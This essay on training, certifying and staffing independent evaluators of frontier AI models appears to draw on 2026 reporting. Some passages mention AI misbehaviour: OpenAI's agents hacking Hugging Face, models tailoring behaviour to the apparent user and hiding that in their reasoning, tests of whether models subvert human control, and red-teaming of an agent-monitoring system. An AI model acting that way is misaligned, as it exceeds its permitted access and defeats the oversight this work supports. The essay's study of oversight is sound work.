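Many working evaluators learned on the job. According to *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) built one of the world's largest safety evaluation teams after November 2023. It presumably trained many recruits while it was still working out its methods. Some of that knowledge is now written down in NAAIMES (2026), a best-practice document from a network of government institutes in nine countries and the European Union. UK AISI explains that the guidance covers comparing models fairly, bringing out their full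 abilities, keeping logs and debugging. It would make a reasonable syllabus for a novice's first few weeks.

The most developed proposal for training auditors comes from AVERI, a nonprofit think tank whose staff led the work on audit levels by Brundage and colleagues. The proposal combines on-the-job learning in teams drawn from several organizations with formal courses and tiered accreditation. The lowest tier would cover AI systems, audit methods and ethics, and auditors could add endorsements in specialties such as alignment or biosecurity. People without accreditation could still do limited work, such as technical analysis. Brundage and colleagues also want to train academic researchers, including graduate students, who often have the technical skills and could use the income. They don't specify how long the training and accreditation would take or what would count as passing. Brundage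 explains in *The Launch of AVERI* that AVERI is planning pilot audits but doesn't intend to become a regular auditor. Other organizations would therefore have to provide most of the on-the-job training.

### Embedded assessors as possible training posts

In late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began letting outside assessors work inside their offices.

| Assessors | What they can examine | Main limits on publication |
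|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic (six people) | Risks from Anthropic's models, with access similar to that of the company's own risk assessors | Anthropic has no veto but can require redactions in predefined categories |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI (six people, four months) | Whether models try to subvert human control in training, testing or internal use | OpenAI can ask for redactions, and must formally confirm employees' remarks unless Apollo can establish them independently |
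| METR at OpenAI | Misbehavior in the company's largest reinforcement learning run | OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The inner workings of models during training | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers, though Goodfire will publish some |
| Transluce at OpenAI (six weeks) | OpenAI's own alignment tests, with a handful of models | OpenAI can ask for redactions, and Transluce can't publish results on internal-only models |

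Anthropic decides whether a finding falls into a category it can redact (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). At OpenAI, Apollo may explain publicly how the conditions limited its work, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* also sets out rules on conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods.

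Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised "employee level" access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive, and Transluce agrees that its access isn't comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but thinks Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work for OpenAI. A trainee in such a role might learn more about helping a developer than about checking one.

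Even restricted posts would show trainees things they can't see from outside. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the final version of a model could not have caught some recent incidents, because they began much earlier in development. Someone who has only tested finished models has little idea what an ordinary training run looks like, let alone a strange one.

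The published terms of Transluce's pilot with OpenAI don't seem to rule out trainees. OpenAI must approve each person Transluce sends, but *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* lists security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest as grounds for screening, not lack of experience. A six-week post is probably too short, since a novice would spend much of it learning where to find things. A team of six with four months could more easily include one trainee who had already worked on several ordinary evaluations. That trainee would also see experts struggle with real evidence. In the October assessment at Anthropic, much of the redacted material could plausibly be read in several ways, and METR reports that researchers on both sides were unsure how to interpret it.

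### One trainee's route to qualification

The pathway below combines practices from other professions, and no organization runs it. The lengths and pass marks are guesses that a first group of trainees would help correct.

| Stage | Ability it targets | What passes or fails the trainee | Strength of the case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work sample (three hours) | Noticing and reasoning | Scores from two markers who don't know whose work it is | Moderate |
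| Basic instruction (two months) | Knowledge of models, testing and auditing | An examination, part written and part practical | Moderate, for modest gains |
| Known-answer cases (two months) | Discrimination and a sensible threshold | Scores on 200 cases | Good for measuring skill, weaker for building it |
| Supervised evaluations (12 to 18 months) | Judgment, skepticism and ethical sensitivity | A file of about 150 findings that a senior has checked | Moderate for judgment, weak for the others |
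| Monthly case conferences | Learning from other people's mistakes | Taking part | Weak, though short debriefs have better support |
| Sign-off for each task | Working alone and knowing when to ask for help | Separate verdicts from two seniors | Weak |
| Blind tests | Attention in ordinary work | Repeated misses mean a return to supervision | Good for checking a team, weak for judging one person |
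| Yearly renewal | Keeping up with new models | New cases and one observed evaluation | Weak |

A hypothetical trainee has spent three years testing hospital networks for security flaws and has never evaluated a model. For her work sample, she gets 30 transcripts and a developer's summary of them, and writes half a page for a hospital's security staff. Nobody tells her that four of the runs stopped early. She has an AI assistant, as she would at work, and some of its answers are wrong. In a 2022 reanalysis of research on hiring, Paul Sackett and colleagues estimated that the correlation with job performance was about 0.33 for work samples and 0.42 for structured interviews. It would make sense to use both and still expect some bad choices.

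Basic instruction covers how models work, the statistics of testing, and the method of listing possible explanations and then eliminating them. Trainees also learn to test a whole AI agent, including the software around the model. According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman of the AI company Hugging Face has noted that better surrounding software could let a weaker model outperform a stronger one. Anyone who can pass the examination on the first day should be able to skip the course, so that it doesn't keep out self-taught people.

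She then judges 200 short cases, half of them faulty. Suppose she catches 75 of the 100 faulty cases and wrongly flags 25 of the sound ones. Her d-prime is 0.674 + 0.674, or about 1.35, with a standard error of about 0.19. This estimate is precise enough to distinguish her from someone who can barely tell faulty cases from sound ones, but not from a colleague who scores 1.5.

Faults are much rarer in real work than in a practice set where half the cases contain one, and people miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare. In a 2005 experiment, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people look for tools in cluttered images, a task a bit like baggage screening. Participants missed about 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and about 30% when only 1% did. A trainee's practice score will therefore probably overstate how many faults she would catch at work. A few long files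 with one fault or none and a couple of auditing games would give a more realistic picture.

For the next 12 to 18 months, the trainee works on real evaluations under senior staff at two or more organizations. Organizations can share such work. In 2026, an employee of METR and one of Redwood Research, both AI safety nonprofits, spent three weeks together attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own agents. The trainee records her view of each doubtful finding before hearing the senior colleague's, and the senior colleague reads the original transcript. The senior colleague also rates each of her decisions to investigate before anyone knows the result.

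Before each report goes out, the trainee lists who will rely on it and what they would want to know. This exercise is meant to build ethical sensitivity. There is little evidence that it would work, but it takes only ten minutes, and it can show the senior that a trainee never thinks of anyone outside the developer's office, which is important to know. If the senior twice catches the trainee claiming to have read transcripts she only skimmed, that should count heavily against qualifying her.

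Monthly conferences use staged cases and don't count toward passing, so that trainees can be frank about their mistakes. The team also holds a short debrief after every evaluation.

A trainee is signed off on each task separately. She might qualify to run a standard cyber test after six months, to interview a developer's engineers after a year, and to lead an evaluation last. Two senior evaluators from different organizations record their verdicts before discussing them. Once she qualifies to lead, a senior evaluator still rereads a sample of her transcripts during the first few evaluations she leads, the stage at which the British obstetric trainees did worst.

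Once qualified, she occasionally comes across an altered transcript in her ordinary work, and discusses any she misses with a colleague. Every year she judges new cases from recent models, and a colleague from elsewhere watches her work. If she fails a task, she returns to supervision for that task only. Someone else has to track the dates, given how easily the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's refresher training fell behind schedule.

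### Where auditors and other overseers need something different

Future evaluators and auditors could share the work sample, most of the basic instruction, the known-answer cases and the conferences. Both jobs involve deciding whether evidence supports a claim, and a lead auditor has to judge evaluators' work. The two groups should train separately once supervised work begins, because evaluators then need practice in designing tests and bringing out a model's abilities, while auditors need practice in sampling records, interviewing staff and applying a standard.

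Some teaching material for auditors already exists. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) provides interview questions for everyone from an organization's leaders to the people its system affects, a rubric for each stage of a system's life, and a template for the report. The researchers tried these on a company's document-tagging tool and a public agency's tool for allocating housing assistance, and interviewed six experts. This is early evidence that the materials are usable, but it doesn't show that a novice would reach the right conclusion with them. The researchers hope that trained, independent professionals will eventually do this work.

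Trainees in each branch should do at least one placement in the other. An auditor who has never run an evaluation may accept a meaningless test score, and an evaluator who has never read a company's decision records may not realize that a riskier internal model exists.

People who supervise systems in use don't need two years of this. A radiologist has years of formation in judging scans and mostly needs to learn how a particular tool fails. A general course is a poor way to teach that, and such a course didn't protect the physicians in Pakistan from flawed recommendations. A hospital could instead spend a day or two having radiologists read scans first without the tool and then with it, including cases where the tool really made errors and many where it was correct. To pass, they would have to overrule the errors and accept the correct outputs. The hospital would repeat the exercise whenever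 the vendor changed the model, and would have to give radiologists the time and authority to disagree with the tool.

### Clearance, confidentiality and pay

Government institutes may require security clearance, particularly for work on weapons. Vetting can take months, and Britain normally expects about five years' residence for its standard check. Trainees could start on public models while they wait. Biosecurity could remain an optional endorsement, so that people who can't get clearance could still qualify for other work.

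Developers will worry that each trainee adds to the risk of leaks. Evaluation organizations are already targets. Attackers stole a METR key for using public models in March 2026, and in May tried to get internal data through a part of its systems that METR had accidentally exposed. METR (2026) believes that neither incident gave anyone access to sensitive information, but treated both as near-misses. To reduce this risk, trainees could work on the developer's computers at its premises, as Transluce's staff will at OpenAI.

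The trainee's file of 150 findings is harder to handle because much of it would be confidential. The organization where she did the work could keep the file and release only the seniors' verdicts. A senior from elsewhere would have to sign the same confidentiality agreement to check it. If the developer refused to give that senior access, the trainee could repeat the task on a practice model while the senior watched.

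Somebody also has to pay trainees for most of two years. Trainees paid by a developer would learn the job while depending on a company they were supposed to judge. Evaluation nonprofits could employ some, and METR's August announcement of about $71 million in new commitments suggests that at least one could afford to. A government institute could also employ trainees and lend them to other organizations. Anthropic aims to propose by December 15, 2026 how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding. The proposal could include paid training posts.

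### Who certifies the first teachers

The pathway depends on senior practitioners whose own judgment nobody has certified. American emergency physicians had this problem in the 1970s, when few had trained in the specialty because its residencies were new. Their board tested its draft examination on medical students, residents and practicing emergency physicians to see whether scores would distinguish the groups. When certification began in 1980, physicians with five years and 7,000 hours of emergency work could take the examination without a residency. The board closed that route in 1988, and some physicians who had missed it later sued.

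AI evaluation could also start with a temporary route, but few people have five years' experience, and experience alone is weak evidence of accuracy. Rival organizations could nominate teachers, who would work through the same 200 known-answer cases as the trainees. Security testers, statisticians and financial auditors from outside the field should help write the cases, so that the nominees aren't graded against their own beliefs. If the nominees did no better than good novices at some task, nobody should issue a certificate for teaching it yet.

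For work without known answers, Brundage and colleagues recommend measuring how often auditors agree and having a second auditor repeat an audit with the same access. Frequent disagreement among the nominees would show that they had no common standard to teach.

Some parts of the job may not be ready for certification. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and that talk of "auditing" such risks may be premature. Trainees should still work on these questions with experienced people. But their certificates should list only the tasks on which someone has measured their performance, such as checking logs or running a standard cyber test, and leave out judging whether a model has hidden aims.

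The body that issues the certificates should be somewhat independent of the teachers. Brundage and colleagues propose a nonprofit overseer of auditors, with standards that governments approve and a board that includes many people from outside both the AI and auditing industries. Until such an overseer exists, the AI Evaluator Forum could appoint a panel to issue certificates. Most of the panel should come from outside the Forum's member organizations, because those organizations employ many of the likely teachers.

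## Whether enough people can be trained in time

Even a good pathway, with a trusted panel to certify its graduates, might produce too few evaluators for the work lawmakers want done. A Massachusetts bill would require independent evaluations of catastrophic risk about every four months and yearly compliance audits. Irwin (2026), in *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem*, reports that too few people have the right skills to staff such a demanding system.

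### Counts and impressions

Nobody appears to have counted the people who can evaluate the most advanced AI models. Kevin Frazier, a law professor who teaches some of the relevant skills, told Irwin that very few people can answer the technical and governance questions involved. Nat Purser of AVERI thinks a concerted effort can overcome the shortage. A column in CPA Practice Advisor goes further, saying Illinois has called for "a profession that does not exist". These are impressions, and some come from people with a stake in the answer. AVERI wants audits to happen, while the trade groups CCIA and SIIA (2026), which represent technology companies, urged Massachusetts to find out whether credible auditors exist before requiring any.

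The available counts don't measure how many people can tell whether a model is hiding its abilities. *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2023) lists 438 people and 189 organizations that audit algorithms or do closely related work, a much broader field, and probably few of those people have that skill. METR had 35 staff in August, according to 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Business Insider report.

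Demand is just as uncertain. More than 100 people signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), a letter asking every frontier AI company to embed several evaluation organizations with different expertise. If eight companies each hosted three teams the size of METR's six-person team at Anthropic, they would need 144 people. The number could be much higher if teams had to match the developer's staff. In Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, argues that nobody can audit a development role that has no counterpart on the audit team.

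There is no obvious shortage of beginners. The Valencia program had far more applicants than places. In late 2025, MATS Research, which runs the fellowship with an auditing stream, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in AI safety. They said there were many talented junior researchers but too few senior people to supervise them, so organizations mostly hired people who needed little supervision. These are impressions too, and they concern AI safety research in general, but they suggest that recruiting more applicants would not help much on its own.

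### Competition with AI companies

METR has offered salaries of up to $503,000. Its founder, Beth Barnes, says it can raise the money to grow but is held back by a lack of suitable people. *METR DFIR Role* (Ottenheimer, 2026), a blog post hostile to METR, quotes a later advertisement for a cyberforensics specialist at $402,048 to $578,583. An employer's difficulty finding enough people at these salaries is better evidence of a shortage than general impressions of the field.

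Kahn (2026) reports in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* that few people have both the technical and the governance knowledge that auditing requires, and that AI companies often lure them away. Unlike a nonprofit, the companies can offer shares as well as salaries. A government institute or a small audit firm would probably struggle to match even METR's pay.

Some people move the other way, from AI companies to outside oversight. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) says he joined METR because he thinks the public can't see what happens inside AI companies. One example doesn't establish a trend, and there seem to be no published figures on how many people move in each direction.

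### How fast a workforce could grow

An illustrative calculation shows how much growth depends on senior people's time. All the inputs are invented. Suppose there are 200 qualified people, and each supervises one trainee for two years. Of the trainees, 80% qualify, and 15% of qualified staff leave each year. After two years, about 72% of the original staff remain, and the new graduates add another 80%. The workforce therefore multiplies every two years by

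$$0.85^2 + 0.80 = 1.5225$$

That gives about 305 qualified people after two years and 464 after four, and the number doubles in about 3.3 years. The table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Qualified people after four years | Time to double |
|---|---|---|
| Original inputs | 464 | 3.3 years |
| Each senior supervises two trainees | 1,079 | 1.6 years |
| Two seniors share one trainee | 252 | 12 years |
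| 7.5% leave each year | 548 | 2.7 years |
| 30% leave each year | 333 | 5.4 years |
| Training takes one year | 1,482 | 1.4 years |
| New graduates wait two years before supervising | 336 | 7.5 years in the long run |

The supervision ratio matters more than attrition. Giving each senior a second trainee more than doubles the four-year total, while halving departures raises it by only 18%. Even if nobody left, the total would be just 648. Higher pay would mainly reduce departures, so a funder with limited money might do more good by paying for seniors' time to teach. Attrition matters most where supervision is scarce. If two seniors shared each trainee, the workforce would shrink once more than about 22.5% of qualified staff left each year.

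A senior with two trainees has less time for each, and MATS Research's interviewees warned that quality falls as the number of trainees rises. But in this calculation, the share who qualify would have to drop from 80% to 40% before the second trainee brought no gain. Overstretched seniors might also pass trainees who weren't ready, which is a greater risk because the calculation would count those trainees as successes. The OCC had one leader for every two trainees, but its trainees were learning a settled job.

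Shortening the training to one year helps even more, because graduates start teaching sooner. Even if only half of the trainees then qualified, there would be 664 people after four years. But the original inputs also include the assumption that graduates can supervise beginners as soon as they qualify. If they need two more years of experience first, growth slows sharply. A partial solution is to let them supervise sooner, but only on tasks that seniors have signed them off on.

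### What goes out of date

AI changes so quickly that some of what a trainee learns at the start of two years of training will be useless by the end. Nobody appears to have measured how quickly evaluators' knowledge goes out of date, so the timescales below are judgments.

| What trainees learn | How long it probably stays useful | When to teach it |
|---|---|---|
| Particular benchmarks, test software and prompting methods | Months | Just before they need it |
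| How current models cheat, fail or react to tests | Months to a year or two | Throughout, from recent transcripts |
| Experimental design and statistics | Decades | Early |
| Standards of evidence and interviewing | Decades | Early, with practice throughout |

Transluce researchers found that models adapt their behavior slightly to who the user appears to be. Older models' written reasoning sometimes showed that they had recognized the person, but Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, told Krywko that this is no longer visible in newer models. Trainees who had learned to look for such remarks might find their absence reassuring, but if they understood the experiment, they could repeat it on a new model by changing the apparent user and keeping the task the same.

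Interviewing skills go out of date slowly because engineers will probably still leave things out when they are busy or defensive. Someone who can get an engineer to explain how a release decision was made will still be useful when today's benchmarks are no longer used. Chiodo thinks auditors mainly need access to people, since having a million documents can be as useless as having none.

The order of training therefore matters at least as much as its length. If trainees spend their first two months on current tools, much of that knowledge will be nearly two years old when they qualify. They need some tools from the beginning to do real work, but they can learn each one in the week before an evaluation that uses it. A long training period would be better spent on supervised work on recent cases, which could stay useful, than on classroom study of current models.

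Qualified evaluators also have to keep learning about new models and methods. If each spends four weeks a year on this, a workforce of 200 loses the equivalent of about 15 full-time people.

### When AI does the beginners' work

Reading transcripts is an obvious first job for a novice evaluator, but AI already does much of it. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) describes how a small METR team investigated the July incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face. The agents left about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of one). The team used AI to analyze them, which cost roughly $400,000 in credits.

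People couldn't have reviewed the transcripts without AI. A transcript of one million tokens would contain roughly 750,000 words. Someone reading 250 words a minute would need about 50 hours to read one, and more than 30 years of full-time work to read them all. No plausible training program would supply enough readers, so evaluators have to rely on AI and learn to check its work.

The people best able to check AI's work learned their trade without AI. MATS Research's interviewees said senior engineers notice when AI-written code has a poor design, while junior engineers often accept it. The interviewees also expected demand for junior technical work to fall within two to five years. If that happens in AI evaluation, each employer will have a reason to hire experienced people and let others do the training, especially since a newly trained evaluator might leave for an AI developer. Eventually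 there would be fewer experienced people to hire. A shared fund for trainees' pay would help, because no single employer would bear the cost of training people who later left.

Experienced people may lose skills too. In 2025, Krzysztof Budzyń, Marcin Romańczyk and colleagues published a study of 19 physicians at four Polish clinics that had started using AI to help spot growths during colonoscopies. Each physician had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In the three months before the clinics introduced AI, the physicians found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of examinations. In the three months afterward, the rate was 22.4% in the examinations they still did without AI.

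The fall is unlikely to be chance, but AI may not have caused it. The study did not compare these clinics with ones that never adopted AI. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI in London, responded that the total number of colonoscopies had risen from 795 to 1,382 between the two periods, so the physicians may have been busier. Detection was also lower than before, at 25.3%, in the examinations that used AI. AI usually helps physicians find more adenomas, so that figure makes a change in workload or patients a more plausible explanation. The study can't show whether the fall lasted.

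An evaluation team could check for the same effect with little effort. Every few months, each evaluator would work without AI to judge a set of transcripts whose correct answers are already known. Falling scores would justify more practice without AI, whatever caused the Polish results.

In *The Fate of Expertise in the Age of AI*, Rousse and Scapini (2026) propose rebuilding apprenticeship partly with AI. Employers would protect some posts for novices and give them limited assignments with real consequences. Novices would compare AI output with known examples, work out why the AI had failed, and hear from a human expert why an answer was or wasn't good enough. They would also share a library of AI failures and meet with other learners. AI could show them many more cases than a traditional apprentice would see.

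The main example in Rousse and Scapini's essay is an accountant they call Maya, whom one of them met through his consulting work. She used ChatGPT to build a revenue reporting system that she couldn't have programmed herself. She caught its errors by comparing the results with her own spreadsheets and the company's accounts, which she understood after 15 years in restaurant accounting. Her case is a good argument for giving AI to experienced people. A novice evaluator has no such background to check against, and Rousse and Scapini agree that novices need some direct training first. They call their answer exploratory, and nobody appears to have tested it.

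A trainee evaluator might start by reading 30 transcripts alone. She would then compare her findings with an AI's, check every disagreement against the original transcripts, and discuss the hardest ones with a senior colleague. This takes more work than letting the AI sort the transcripts, but it preserves the beginner's work that teaches people what an ordinary transcript looks like.

### Faster routes

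Other professions already teach the skills that go out of date slowly. Scientists know how to design an experiment, financial auditors know how to sample records and question managers, and security testers know how to break into systems. They would mainly need to learn about AI models, which would probably take less time than training a graduate with no experience for the whole job, though no published study seems to show how much less.

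People who move into evaluation early from other professions are especially valuable if they can teach. In the growth calculation, one extra qualified person at the start means about 2.3 extra after four years. These recruits might also make evaluation more credible. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reports that some evaluators have faced attacks over their close ties to effective altruism, a movement that has funded much AI safety work. An accountant or a hospital security tester is less likely to have those ties.

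But habits from their old jobs can mislead converts. A financial auditor may expect a complete set of records, and a security tester may stop after finding one way in. Converts should therefore take the same known-answer tests as everyone else. Without a common standard, a firm could give its existing staff a short course and offer cheap audits. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a commentary by a technology auditor, warns of careless auditors undercutting careful ones. That warning serves established firms' interests, but it is plausible because a developer that wants an easy audit has little reason to pay more for a hard one.

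Mixed teams would reduce the need for people who can do everything. Brundage described such "dream teams" to Kahn, combining staff from an audit firm, a security testing firm and an AI safety nonprofit, perhaps with an academic. If each of the 24 embedded teams in the earlier example needed only two specialists in advanced models, the total would be 48 instead of 144. The other four members of each team would still have to understand enough to notice when the specialists were wrong. Someone would also have to combine the team's findings, and a lead who understood only part of the evidence might defer to whoever sounded most confident.

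Government could do some of the work at first. Representative Sara Jacobs told Irwin that she and Representative Don Beyer are drafting a bill under which government would do part of the evaluating while private organizations build their capacity. A public agency could concentrate scarce experts on the riskiest models, and its staff wouldn't depend on a developer for their next contract. However, hiring people away from nonprofits wouldn't increase the total number of evaluators, and public agencies may struggle to hire any. *The RAISE Act Still Lacks A Meaningful Third-Party Assessment Regime*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the New York office that receives AI safety reports lacks the necessary expertise. The UK AI Security Institute has shown that a government can build a large team quickly, but a US state would have a smaller budget and would recruit after many of the best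 people had found jobs.

Lawmakers can also match the amount of oversight they require to the number of people qualified to do it. In Illinois's first compliance audits, due from 2028, auditors will check whether a company follows its own safety framework, and mixed teams led by experienced auditors could probably do much of that work. Evaluating catastrophic risk every four months requires more people who can judge what a model can do. Massachusetts could begin with one such evaluation a year for the most capable models and increase the frequency as more evaluators qualify.

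CCIA and SIIA prefer Virginia's approach. Legislation there calls for a study of, among other things, whether licensing independent verification organizations is feasible. A study could supply the missing count of qualified people. But if a state waits for a full workforce before requiring anything, few people will have a reason to train for the work. A fixed starting date with modest initial requirements would give employers a reason to take on trainees now.
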